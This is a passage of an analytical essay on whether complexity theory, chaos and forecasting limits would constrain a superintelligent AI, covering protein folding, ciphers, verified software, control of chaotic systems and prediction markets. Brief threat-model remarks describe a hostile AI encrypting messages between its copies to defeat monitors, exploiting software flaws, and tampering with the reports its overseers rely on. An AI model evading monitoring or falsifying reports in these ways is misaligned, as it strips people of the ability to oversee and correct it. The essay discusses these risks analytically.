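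Not every problem allows such good approximations. On a map, a detour through a third city cannot be shorter than the direct route. If the cost of travel between each pair of cities could instead be any number, no fast method could guarantee a tour within even a thousand times the minimum cost, unless P equals NP. Aaronson adds that our experience is biased, because people do not attempt searches they believe to be hopeless. For example, nobody tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, by searching through every possible proof up to a billion lines long.

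### Faster machines and more of them

The third premise is that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that complexity theory by design leaves out constant factors, such as processor speed and code quality. One agent can be a million times faster than another even if their running times grow at the same rate.

The table shows where this reply works. If the computation required grows as *n*², the faster agent can solve problems 1,000 times larger, which is a large advantage. If it grows as 2ⁿ, the agent can solve problems only twenty units larger. The essay suggests that better hardware and code could let an agent double the size of the problem or increase it tenfold. This is realistic for the first three rows, but for large problems in the last row an agent needs a shortcut or an approximation.

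An AI could also obtain more computers. Naam's follow-up post leaves out improvements in hardware that come from elsewhere. According to the essay, a powerful agent would acquire thousands or millions of times more computing power if it needed to. Naam had also described the chip maker Intel as a greater-than-human intelligence that had not run away. A commenter on SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) objected that Intel's combined intelligence was growing rapidly as its people used better chips. Complexity theory can't settle whether an AI could obtain so much hardware against human resistance, because that depends on money, factories and electricity.

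*Complexity no Bar to AI* also questions Naam's 70% figure, since an AI that can copy itself already has a successor 100% as intelligent as itself. More importantly, it argues that intelligence need not grow forever to matter, because growth that levels off far above the human range would still leave people behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an analysis published by the research organisation Forethought, partly supports Naam by finding that growth that heads for infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. But it also describes faster-than-exponential growth that never heads for infinity in a finite time, so intelligence could still rise very fast even if an infinite jump is ruled out.

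Chess engines built up a huge lead despite diminishing returns, and the essay finds a similar pattern among animals. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A cat does not seem eleven times as good as a mouse at anything, yet humans have transformed the planet. But neuron counts are a crude measure of intelligence, since elephants have about three times as many as people. Humans also owe much of their power to writing and cooperation.

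The reconstructed argument also assumes that if one AI has small effects, all AIs together do too. This is doubtful because AIs can be copied. Producing a human Go champion takes at least fifteen years of training and a search through millions of children for talent, whereas anyone who has the program AlphaZero can copy it to another computer. A million copies of an ordinary engineer could do a great deal without solving any problem that one engineer cannot solve.

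Aaronson replies that if P and NP differ, this limits all ordinary digital computation and probably human brains too. To defeat humanity, robots would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution, not fast solutions to NP-hard problems. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually gives a good answer without guaranteeing one. A shared limit therefore does not imply equal ability, but Aaronson's point does not show how much better a machine's heuristics could be.

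### Protein folding

Naam wrote that even some important cases of protein folding are exponentially difficult. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it works in the body by folding into a particular shape. Biologists had long wanted to predict this shape from the amino acid sequence because determining it in a laboratory can take months or years.

Every two years, researchers test their prediction methods in a competition called CASP. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined but not yet published, so competitors cannot look up the answers. In the 14th round in 2020, six years after Naam's essay, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100. A score of about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory result. AlphaFold 2's typical error along the backbone of the chain was about one ten-billionth of a metre,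 less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was about three times as large.

AlphaFold predicts protein structures without having found a fast method for an NP-hard problem. It learned from the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had already published, and from comparisons between related proteins in different species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The forum post *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* explains why such clues are enough. Standard mathematical models of folding are NP-hard when they allow any sequence, but living things use a tiny and very regular subset of sequences, with a few thousand families of shapes.

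The post responds to Yudkowsky's claim that AI's success was predictable because evolution had already found proteins that fold reliably. It agrees that the success was unsurprising, but attributes it to the regularity of natural proteins and the large amount of data about them. It overstates the limits of this approach when it says that a method specialised for natural proteins is guaranteed to fail outside that subset. If P and NP differ, every fast method must fail on some sequences, but it may work on many that evolution never tried. Protein designers routinely use AlphaFold and similar systems to check whether a new design is likely to fold as intended.

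AlphaFold 2 also left much of the problem unsolved. It predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it, and many proteins switch between several shapes or have parts with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced in 2024, extended prediction to proteins combined with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In the 16th round of CASP, whose assessments appeared in 2025, the best methods predicted the correct fold for nearly all individual protein units. They were much less reliable at predicting the structures of RNA and of antibodies attached to their targets, and how strongly a drug binds.

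So Naam's theory was correct, but it was a poor guide to how soon a useful answer would arrive. His example still applies where data are scarce. An AI designing molecular machines unlike anything in nature could not learn from billions of years of evolution, and would have to combine rough calculations with slow laboratory work. But its lead over aided humans would be small in predicting ordinary protein shapes, because biologists already have AlphaFold.

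### Ciphers and the defender's advantage

The hard problems discussed so far apply equally to both sides. A limit that both sides share does not help the weaker one, so Pebblebed's image of an AI surrounded by the same hard problems as people offers little reassurance. A hard problem can help the defender when only the attacker has to solve it.

Encryption is designed to scramble a message so that anyone with the secret key can read it, while everyone else faces an enormous search. In a 1955 letter to the US National Security Agency, which Aaronson quotes, the mathematician John Nash conjectured that for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers, the work of finding the key grows exponentially with the key's length.

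A common modern cipher uses a key of 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. An attacker testing a billion billion keys per second would need about five trillion years on average to find the right one. If the attacker became a million times faster, the defender could restore the old margin by adding twenty binary digits to the key, which would barely slow down the cipher's users. Defenders therefore benefit from the difficulty shown in the last row of the table, which seemed to be a problem for ambitious planners.

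The protection does not depend on how intelligent the attacker is, provided that no shortcut exists. This assumption is stronger than the conjecture that P and NP differ, because a cipher must be hard to break for nearly every randomly chosen key, not just in the worst case. Some widely used ciphers rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, but a large quantum computer could do this quickly. The US standards agency published replacements in 2024 that should resist quantum computers, but nobody has proved that they will.

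The evidence for these assumptions is that many capable people have tried to break the ciphers and failed. That is reassuring against human attackers but somewhat less so against a superintelligence, which might find a method that people have missed. The one-time pad avoids this problem by using a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Every message of that length is then equally consistent with the scrambled text, so even unlimited computing power reveals nothing more about the content. But users must exchange huge keys in advance, which makes the one-time pad impractical for most purposes.

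A cipher can keep an AI from reading a message or forging an order, but it does not stop the AI from designing a weapon or earning money. An AI can also use ciphers itself, so people who wanted to monitor messages between copies of a hostile AI could face the same hopeless search for the key.

### Verified software and its gaps

Attackers often get into computers through programming errors. Programmers usually look for errors by testing, but they cannot test every input. In formal verification, they instead write a mathematical proof that a program always does what its specification requires, and a second program checks the proof. If the proof is correct and its assumptions hold, no attacker can find an input that makes the program violate the specification.

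The best-known verified program is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a proof that its roughly 9,000 lines of code match their specification. The proof rules out whole classes of common flaws, such as writing data outside the memory set aside for it. It took about twenty person-years, which helps explain why verified programs are still rare.

AI tools could reduce this cost. A proof can be hard to find but easy to check, so people can accept one from an AI they do not trust, as long as they trust the checker and understand exactly what it proves. Barak and Edelman also hope that verified systems can serve as a defence.

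Real systems are much less secure than these guarantees suggest. *Complexity no Bar to AI* draws on documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency in 2013. They show that the agency had many ways to collect secrets without solving the mathematical problem behind a cipher. It obtained keys, exploited faulty software, compromised equipment and read data where it was unencrypted. The essay concludes that the exact difficulty of a problem such as factoring is often "among the least of the factors" that determine whether a system is secure.

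Verification has similar gaps. A specification may leave out something important, and a proof about software usually assumes that the hardware works as its designers describe. In 2018 researchers showed that many common processors could leak information between programs that were supposed to be separate, even when the software had no errors. Verifying software also doesn't cover the people who install the system, hold its passwords and decide whom to let in.

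A superintelligent attacker would look for these gaps rather than try to break the cipher. Its lead would matter a great deal, because most existing software contains undiscovered errors and the attacker needs only one route. But defenders can search for the same gaps, and no attacker, however intelligent, can exploit a flaw they have removed. Billions of lines of code in use are unverified, so people's protection will depend on how much of it they can repair or replace before they face such an attacker.

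## Pinball and the control of chaotic systems

Unlike a strong cipher, which stops an attacker who cannot do enough computing, chaos limits even an agent with unlimited computing power, because any error in measuring the present, however small, eventually ruins a forecast. In a 2023 post for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger calculated how soon this happens in pinball and drew a conclusion about the skill of every possible player.

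### How uncertainty grows from bounce to bounce

In Heninger's simplified version of the game, three disks stand in a triangle on a flat board, and a ball bounces between them without losing speed. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two disks is 5 cm. The player launches the ball once and tries to keep it among the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball could take either of two parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, the paths strike it at points where its surface faces in directions that differ by at least *d*/*R* radians. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so the bounce doubles this difference, and the paths separate at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart. With Heninger's measurements, 2*L*/*R* equals 5, so every bounce multiplies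 the uncertainty by at least five.

Heninger assumes that nobody can place the ball more precisely than the diameter of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Twelve bounces multiply this uncertainty by 5¹², or about 244 million, to about 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should strike the centre of a disk could miss it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence can predict the game for more than 12 bounces.

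He supports the atomic limit partly with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a more precise position makes the velocity less certain. For something as heavy as a steel ball, that principle alone would allow much greater precision, although the vibrating atoms on the surfaces of the ball and the disks would still limit it. The exact figure makes little difference, because a ball placed a thousand times more precisely would stay predictable for only about four more bounces. Heninger and Johnson call this a logarithmic return, because each extra bounce requires another fivefold improvement in precision.

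People are well below this limit. If a player launches the ball with millimetre accuracy, the uncertainty exceeds the radius of a disk at the second bounce. Heninger thinks a superintelligence with better cameras and better-machined parts might still predict the ball's path after eight bounces, when people no longer could. The limit is low in absolute terms, but it is about six times the number of bounces people can predict from a good launch.

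### What expert players do

Heninger infers a limit on skill from the limit on prediction. If you cannot predict what will happen, he writes, "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well". He then considers the objection that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professional players usually catch the ball with a flipper, one of the two small bats at the bottom of the board. They aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns the ball to the flippers, and they avoid the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. Heninger adds that this makes the game boring, and guesses that designers made some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

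Gwern Branwen replied that this concession defeats the inference. The calculation assumes that nobody touches the ball, while a player's skill lies in deciding when and how to touch it. Branwen also pointed out that the argument doesn't depend on the number 12, since Heninger could have drawn the same conclusion about skill from 120 bounces. Good players can keep a ball in play for so long that fatigue may limit their scores more than physics does.

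Branwen is right about pinball scores, but Heninger's limit applies to the simplified game, where only bounces between the disks count and the player cannot touch the ball after the launch. Experts can avoid the chaos because the real machine also has a predictable region where they can score. An opponent who could remove that region would make their skill much less useful, and the designers who added extra balls were trying to do roughly that.

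Heninger does not conclude that a superintelligence would be weak. On an AI Impacts page, he doubts that aided humans could compete with one. He also writes there that a machine could outplay people at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board. His inference from limits on prediction to limits on skill is therefore stronger than his view of the danger requires.

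### Correcting the ball at every bounce

Suppose the rules allow a controller to act while the ball is among the disks, using a camera above the board and a magnet below it. After each bounce, the controller measures the ball's position and moves it to within 1 mm of the intended path. The next bounce increases the error to up to 5 mm, and the controller reduces it to within 1 mm again. The error never exceeds 5 mm, whether the ball bounces 12 times or 12,000. Yet with the magnet off, the controller could not predict the ball's position three bounces later.

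The controller can also act less often, but then each correction must be more precise.

| Bounces between corrections | Growth of the error | Precision needed to keep the error under 2 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times | 4 mm |
| 2 | 25 times | 0.8 mm |
| 3 | 125 times | 0.16 mm |
| 6 | about 16,000 times | about 0.001 mm |
| 12 | about 244 million times | less than the diameter of an atom |

The last row is Heninger's game, in which the player acts once and then watches. An ordinary camera would be precise enough for the first row, which has the same ball and board.

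Speed matters as much as precision. A ball moving at one metre per second crosses the gap between two disks in a twentieth of a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to something they see, and by then four bounces have multiplied the error by 625. Although the calculation is simple, a person would react too slowly to replace the magnet.

A fast controller also needs less force. If the magnet has the whole twentieth of a second to shift the ball 5 mm sideways and stop its sideways motion, it must pull with a force of about 0.8 times the ball's weight. If measuring and calculating take up four-fifths of that time, the magnet must pull 25 times as hard. Two agents with the same 12-bounce limit on prediction can therefore differ greatly in how well they can control the ball.

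### How much a controller must measure

Before each correction, the ball may be up to 5 mm to either side of its intended path, a range 10 mm wide. The correction brings it within 1 mm of that path, a range 2 mm wide. To make the correction, the controller must find out which fifth of the 10 mm range the ball is in. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, and identifying one of five equal parts takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

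By the data-rate theorem, if errors in a linear system multiply by a factor *a* at every step, any controller, however well designed, needs on average at least log₂ *a* bits of measurement per step to keep them bounded. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter proved a general version, and *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (Nair and Evans, 2005) extended the result to systems with random disturbances.

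The formula does not contain the prediction horizon, the time beyond which a forecast is no better than the system's long-run averages. A system that nobody can predict for more than a second may need very little measurement to control, as long as the measurements keep arriving. At 20 bounces per second, the pinball controller needs about 46 bits per second, far less than a telephone call uses.

Disturbances raise the requirement slightly. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, study the equation

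*X*ₙ₊₁ = *aX*ₙ + *Z*ₙ − *U*ₙ,

where *X* is the error, *Z* is a random disturbance and *U* is the controller's correction. The controller learns about *X* only by receiving one of *M* possible messages at each step. Kostina and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient *M* is the whole-number part of *a* plus one, which is six messages for a factor of five.

Five messages are not enough because they divide the range of possible errors by five and the next bounce multiplies it by five, so nothing removes the uncertainty that each disturbance adds. With six messages and disturbances of at most *B*, the largest possible error *C* settles where *C* = (5/6)*C* + *B*, which gives *C* = 6*B*. Disturbances of up to 1 mm per bounce then leave the ball within 6 mm of its path, or within 2 mm if there are ten messages. Even a perfect measurement could not guarantee better than 1 mm, because the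 next disturbance comes after the measurement. Further precision therefore has sharply diminishing returns, but the controller has enough precision to control the ball long before they set in.

The theorem gives a minimum for the measurements alone. It assumes the controller can push as hard as the correction requires and that its messages arrive on time. *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels* (Okano and Ishii, 2012) explains that the growth of errors also limits how many messages a controller can lose. In the pinball example, each lost measurement multiplies the squared error by 25, so if more than one measurement in 25 goes missing at random, the average squared error grows without limit.

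Messages can also be corrupted. Anant Sahai and Sanjoy Mitter prove in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* that if any message might be garbled, the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size increases. A controller can therefore perform well on average and still occasionally suffer a very large error. In Kostina and colleagues' model, the controller recovers by searching wider and wider ranges until it finds the system again. In pinball, one large error ends the game even if the average error is small, because a ball that has fallen between the flippers can't be recovered.

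Chaotic systems are also nonlinear. The theorem also applies to keeping a nonlinear system near a chosen state, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), but bringing the system there from far away is a fundamentally different problem. If errors can grow in many independent directions, the controller needs enough bits for all of them combined and a way to influence each one.

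### Steering chaos with small pushes

*Complexity no Bar to AI* paraphrases a hopeful remark by John von Neumann about controlling unstable processes. He was talking about the weather, and the first half of his remark was that people would predict all the stable processes. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who reported the remark, argued in *Infinite in All Directions* (1988) that von Neumann's plan had failed because chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable. In Dyson's view, a small push only turns one chaotic motion into another.

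Two years later, *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990), a four-page paper from the University of Maryland, showed that this is not always so. Its method relies on the regular cycles hidden in chaotic motion. In the three-disk game, for example, a ball moving exactly along the line between the centres of two disks would bounce back and forth forever. The slightest error sends it elsewhere, so nobody sees this cycle in practice, but a controller can keep the ball in it. The method has six steps.

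1. Record the system for a while and find some of its unstable cycles. This needs only measurements, not the equations of motion.
2. Choose the cycle that serves the purpose best, and look at the system once per cycle, so that the whole cycle appears as a single point.
3. From the recordings, find the direction in which errors near this point shrink, the direction in which they grow, and how fast they do so. Then change one adjustable setting slightly, such as a voltage, and note how far the point moves.
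4. Wait until the system comes close to the point by itself.
5. Adjust the setting so that the system's next pass falls on the line along which errors shrink. The system then approaches the cycle without further help.
6. Repeat the adjustment whenever noise pushes the system away.

The adjustments are small because the controller acts only when the system is already close to where it should be. Sensitivity also helps by amplifying their effects. In the pinball game, moving the ball sideways by a thousandth of a millimetre changes its position six bounces later by about 16 mm, whereas in a stable system the effect would die away. Ott and colleagues therefore describe chaos as a possible advantage for engineers, who could switch one machine between many cycles by changing only the small adjustments.

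However, a draught that moves the ball by a thousandth of a millimetre has the same effect as a deliberate push. To choose where the ball goes by pushing it six bounces ahead, someone must know its path to that precision and be able to exclude or correct other disturbances. A later push requires more force but less foresight.

The waiting in the fourth step can also be long. Ott and colleagues derive a formula for it and test it on the Hénon map, a pair of simple equations that produce chaos, using 128 random starting points for each size of adjustment. If *p* is the largest adjustment allowed, the average wait is proportional to *p*^(−γ), where

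γ = 1 + ln *g* / (2 ln(1/*s*)).

Here *g* is the factor by which errors grow in the unstable direction on each pass, and *s* is the factor by which they shrink in the stable direction. For the version of the map in the test, *g* is about 1.92 and *s* about 0.16, so γ is about 1.18. Making the largest adjustment ten times smaller therefore makes the average wait about 15 times longer. Strong noise adds further delays because it occasionally pushes the system off its cycle, and the controller has to wait for it to return.

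A controller can shorten the wait by using small pushes to guide the system towards the chosen cycle. The review *The control of chaos* calls this the targeting problem. NASA solved a version of it in the early 1980s with a spacecraft launched to study the solar wind. The gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun makes some orbits very sensitive to small changes. Flight controllers used small engine burns and several passes of the Moon to send the spacecraft to a comet, which it reached in 1985. Early pushes worked very well here because spacecraft orbits are predictable for months and are rarely disturbed.

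Within months, experimenters applied the Maryland method to a physical system and switched it between two cycles at will. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott and Spano, 1995) reviews related methods that others had since used on lasers, chemical reactions and heart tissue. Some systems change faster than a controller can measure them and respond. For these, *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) describes a method that calculates each correction one or more cycles before it is due. A slower controller therefore needs a longer forecast, and errors in that forecast can grow with each cycle of delay.

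Dyson's pessimism is still reasonable for systems with very many unstable motions. In many experimental fusion reactors, magnets adjust the vertical position of a hot gas thousands of times per second, because the gas would otherwise hit the wall almost at once. Engineers control that motion well, but they can't control each turbulent eddy in the gas.

### Forecasting and steering the weather

The atmosphere has far more unstable motions than any of these laboratory systems, and nobody can enclose or rerun it. Meteorologists generally put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks, a little beyond the ten days that AI Impacts gives. A superintelligence could therefore forecast only a little further ahead than people already can. It might gain more by improving forecasts for the next few days, such as by predicting a thunderstorm's location more exactly.

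People have tried to control storms since at least September 1961, when an aircraft dropped eight canisters of silver iodide into the wall of cloud around the eye of Hurricane Esther. A second aircraft measured weaker winds near the eye, and the United States government then ran Project Stormfury from 1962 to 1981 to test whether seeding clouds this way weakens hurricanes. The project never established that it does. Silver iodide freezes water that is still liquid below its normal freezing point, and Hugh Willoughby and colleagues concluded in 1985 that hurricanes contain too little of this water and too much natural ice for seeding to work. They also found that untreated hurricanes often change in the way researchers had expected treated ones to.

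The silver iodide had too little effect on the storm, and the researchers could not tell from their measurements whether it had worked. Neither problem had much to do with the two-week limit. Ordinary cloud seeding, which aims to produce rain, has a similar weakness. *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) points out that seeding works only in air that already holds more moisture than it can keep as vapour. Its value against dangerous weather is unclear.

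Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun developed a fairer computer test of whether small pushes could do better. In earlier simulations, researchers compared a storm with and without an intervention, and chose the intervention as if they knew exactly how the untreated storm would develop. In Miyoshi and Sun's test, called a control simulation experiment, one run of the model stands in for the real atmosphere. The controller has only imperfect observations of that run, from which it estimates the current state. It makes forecasts from that estimate, which go wrong just as a real forecaster's would, and then applies a small push to the run.

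Miyoshi and Sun used a simple three-variable model that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Its state traces a shape like a butterfly's wings and switches between the wings at irregular intervals. Their controller ran three forecasts at a time and pushed the system slightly whenever one of them showed a switch. According to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022), this kept the system on one wing at least 80% of the time.

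Miyoshi and Sun's method fails if it looks fewer than 200 time steps ahead. In *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024), Yohei Sawada reports that a newer method works with shorter forecasts and smaller pushes. Miyoshi and Sun's method chooses a push using only the best and worst of its forecasts, while Sawada's uses the information in all of them. The system was as chaotic as before, so the improvement came from the better algorithm. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (2023), Sun, Miyoshi and Richard also used small pushes to prevent extreme events in a larger model, again with incomplete observations.

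*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) moved from such toy models to a detailed simulation of a tropical cyclone (the general term for hurricanes and typhoons). Every hour for 72 simulated hours, the controller observed the storm, ran 100 one-hour forecasts and selected where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air. The aim was to weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. The best place to intervene was usually about 250 km from the centre, and it moved around the storm over time. The storm weakened in every version of the experiment except the one, out of six, that confined the interventions to the fewest places.

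A one-hour forecast was thus enough to weaken a simulated storm over three days. Each intervention could also cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, whereas an earlier study of cooling the sea surface found that about 100,000 would be needed. Sawada and colleagues do not claim that people could weaken a real cyclone this way. Their controller received hourly readings from about a million points in the air, far more than any real network provides. It also used the same model for its forecasts as for the storm itself, so its forecasts had no errors caused by a mistaken theory of how storms work.

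The interventions required are still enormous. They removed about half a gram of water per kilogram of air from a layer 500 metres deep, which over 1,000 square kilometres amounts to more than a quarter of a million tonnes. Sawada and colleagues compare this removal to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25–50%. They suggest that a chemical film on the water might achieve this, since such films have cut evaporation by up to half under idealised conditions. Someone would have to spread the film in a cyclone and keep moving the operation as the best location changed.

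Later work has not yet closed this gap. A research programme in Japan aims to find ways of reducing heavy rain by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026). Other researchers propose "Weather Jiu-Jitsu", which would divert dangerous weather with small, well-timed pushes. They acknowledge in *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) that their model leaves out the physical means of delivering the pushes. *A Real-Time Remote-Sensing-Guided Decision-Support Framework for Cloud-Seeding Operations* (2026) describes a field demonstration that used a weather satellite and a fast-scanning radar to guide cloud seeding as conditions changed. This addresses the sensing problem but not the lack of force.

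An AI that was much better than people at finding weak points in a storm would still need aircraft or ships to exploit them, and its opponents could see and interfere with those craft. So a superintelligence would have little extra ability to predict the weather and, for now, little extra ability to control it. The limit on control comes mostly from equipment, though, and better equipment could loosen it.

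### When adjustment can replace long forecasts

*Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021), by the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen, compares the value of forecasts at different ranges. In its model, a decision-maker tries to adapt to changing conditions. Being poorly adapted causes losses, but so does changing course. Forecasts of the near future can partly replace forecasts of the distant future, because the decision-maker can adjust again later. Millner and Heyen find that short-range forecasts can matter much more than long-range ones, even when adjusting causes large losses, the distant future is very uncertain and the decision-maker cares a lot about it.

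The value of long-range prediction depends on how hard it is to change a decision later. A shopkeeper who restocks every morning needs to know roughly what customers will buy this week. An engineer choosing the height of a dam needs to know about floods decades from now, because raising the dam later would cost too much. A longer prediction horizon is therefore most useful to an agent that must commit itself early. Chaos also limits a company's long-term forecasts, but this matters less when managers can revise their decisions, as they often can.

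*Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) draws the same distinction between a single intervention at the start and a series of interventions with measurements in between. It describes the series as highly effective for chaotic and uncertain systems. Chaos is therefore a strong objection to the story of the confined system and its single remark, but a much weaker one to a plan with regular corrections.

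Anyone who argues that a system can be controlled because feedback is possible has to show that the controller can measure the system often enough, respond before errors grow too large, apply enough force to correct them, and keep its access to the system. The pinball magnet meets all four conditions, while Project Stormfury failed at least those for measurement and force. A superintelligence would probably have its clearest advantage in responding quickly and working out where to push. Its sensors, force and access would depend more on its equipment and on what its opponents allow.

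An opponent can defeat such a controller without outthinking it, by blocking its view of the ball. If someone covers the camera above the pinball board for three bounces, an error of 1 mm grows to more than 12 cm, and the ball is lost however well the controller understood its motion. People trying to keep control of an AI system are vulnerable in the same way if it acts faster than they can check its work or can tamper with the reports they rely on.

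## Forecasting world events

Meteorologists can estimate the limit of weather forecasting from the equations of the atmosphere. Nobody has such equations for elections or wars, so the best evidence about their predictability is how well people and machines have forecast them so far. In 2026 AI systems became roughly as accurate as skilled human forecasters, and researchers disagree about how much more they can improve.

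### The claim that people are near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines beat people at chess because people calculate slowly, and that few other real-world mental tasks reward speed in this way. They write that in many areas irreducible error is high and human performance is "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

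This claim about headroom supplies the premise missing from an argument based only on ceilings, and it is specific enough to test. However, Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how large a lead would count as meaningful, and they admit that they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

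Irreducible error depends on the information available to the forecaster, as Yan and Rahal (2024) point out in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*. An outsider can only estimate the chance that a company will bid for a rival, but the company's directors may already have decided. In a conflict, each side knows its own plans and must guess the other's. An AI that was no better than people at forecasting public events could still foresee a crisis that it was secretly preparing. People who kept their countermeasures secret would have the same advantage over the AI.

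### The Brier score and its floor

Forecasting studies often measure accuracy with the Brier score. The forecaster states a probability *f*, and the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Researchers average (*f* − *o*)² over many questions, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who knew every outcome would score 0, and one who always said 50% would score 0.25.

Suppose an event has a true chance *p*, in the sense that nothing anyone can find out in time would improve on that figure. The expected Brier score is then

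*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The first term is the irreducible error, which is the lowest average score possible. The second is the error the forecaster adds. If the true chance is 80%, a perfect forecaster says 80% and scores 0.16 on average, while someone who says 70% scores 0.17. On a chart of average scores, the two forecasters would look almost equally good.

Nobody can observe the floor on forecasting error directly, because each election happens only once and its result doesn't reveal the true chances. Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster has reached the floor either. If half of 100 candidates have a 90% chance of winning and half have a 10% chance, a forecaster who can't tell the two groups apart and says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while one who gives each candidate's true chance scores 0.09 (lower is better).

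### What a lead of 0.01 can buy

On a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events. Suppose a contract costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens, and a bettor knows that the true chance is 80%. Her forecast beats the market's by 0.01 on average on the Brier score. Her money grows fastest in the long run if she stakes a share (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of it, where *p* is the true chance and *q* is the price in dollars. In this example, the share is one-third.

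A win then multiplies her money by 8/7 and a loss multiplies it by 2/3. With 80 wins and 20 losses in 100 independent bets, she ends with (8/7)⁸⁰ × (2/3)²⁰, or about 13 times what she started with. This is the typical result, but there is about a 13% chance that she wins 75 bets or fewer and loses money overall.

The same lead on the Brier score can be worth much more or less than this.

| True chance | Market price | Lead on the Brier score | Best stake | Typical growth over 100 bets |
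|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 cents | 0.01 | one-sixth | about 8-fold |
| 80% | 70 cents | 0.01 | one-third | about 13-fold |
| 98% | 88 cents | 0.01 | five-sixths | about 1,000-fold |

In the last row, the market gives a 12% chance that the event will not happen, six times the true 2%, but the Brier score reflects only the ten-point difference. *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, which compares three statistical models with a prediction market for the American elections of November 2024, therefore judges a model by the profit a trader would make by relying on its forecasts. The paper argues that average daily Brier scores can reward flaws in a model.

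Real markets do not allow such growth for long. The bettor's own purchases push the price towards 80 cents, and a market with few traders can absorb only small bets. Many events are also correlated, so a hundred contracts that depend on the same election are closer to one bet than to a hundred. The bettor must also be right about her lead. If she believes the chance is 80% when it is 70%, the same stakes will typically cost her about 94% of her money over 100 bets.

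A developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports asking the developer whether he could repeat this. The developer said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar systems were now competing with him. His result is also a poor guide to how the average bettor does, because small losses are rarely reported. Another company, FutureSearch, earned 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio.

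Outside markets, a more accurate forecast matters only when it changes a decision. A government that would evacuate an embassy if the risk of an attack exceeded 10% would evacuate it whether the forecast was 70% or 80%. A small advantage in accuracy helps most when someone faces many close decisions and can act on all of them.

### Guesses at the headroom

People have already greatly improved on ordinary forecasting. In a tournament in the early 2010s, researchers picked out the most accurate 2% of their volunteers, who became known as superforecasters, and put them in teams. In 2015 the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were therefore well below the limit of possible accuracy, but this does not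 show how close the superforecasters were to it.

Combining forecasts is another way to test whether they can be improved. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* examines seven months of forecasts for closely fought states in the 2020 American presidential election. A simple average of The Economist's statistical model and the prices on the PredictIt market was more accurate overall than either one. Averaging would not be expected to improve a forecast that already made perfect use of the available information, so this is evidence that neither did. The evidence comes from a single election, though, in which the results of different states were closely linked.

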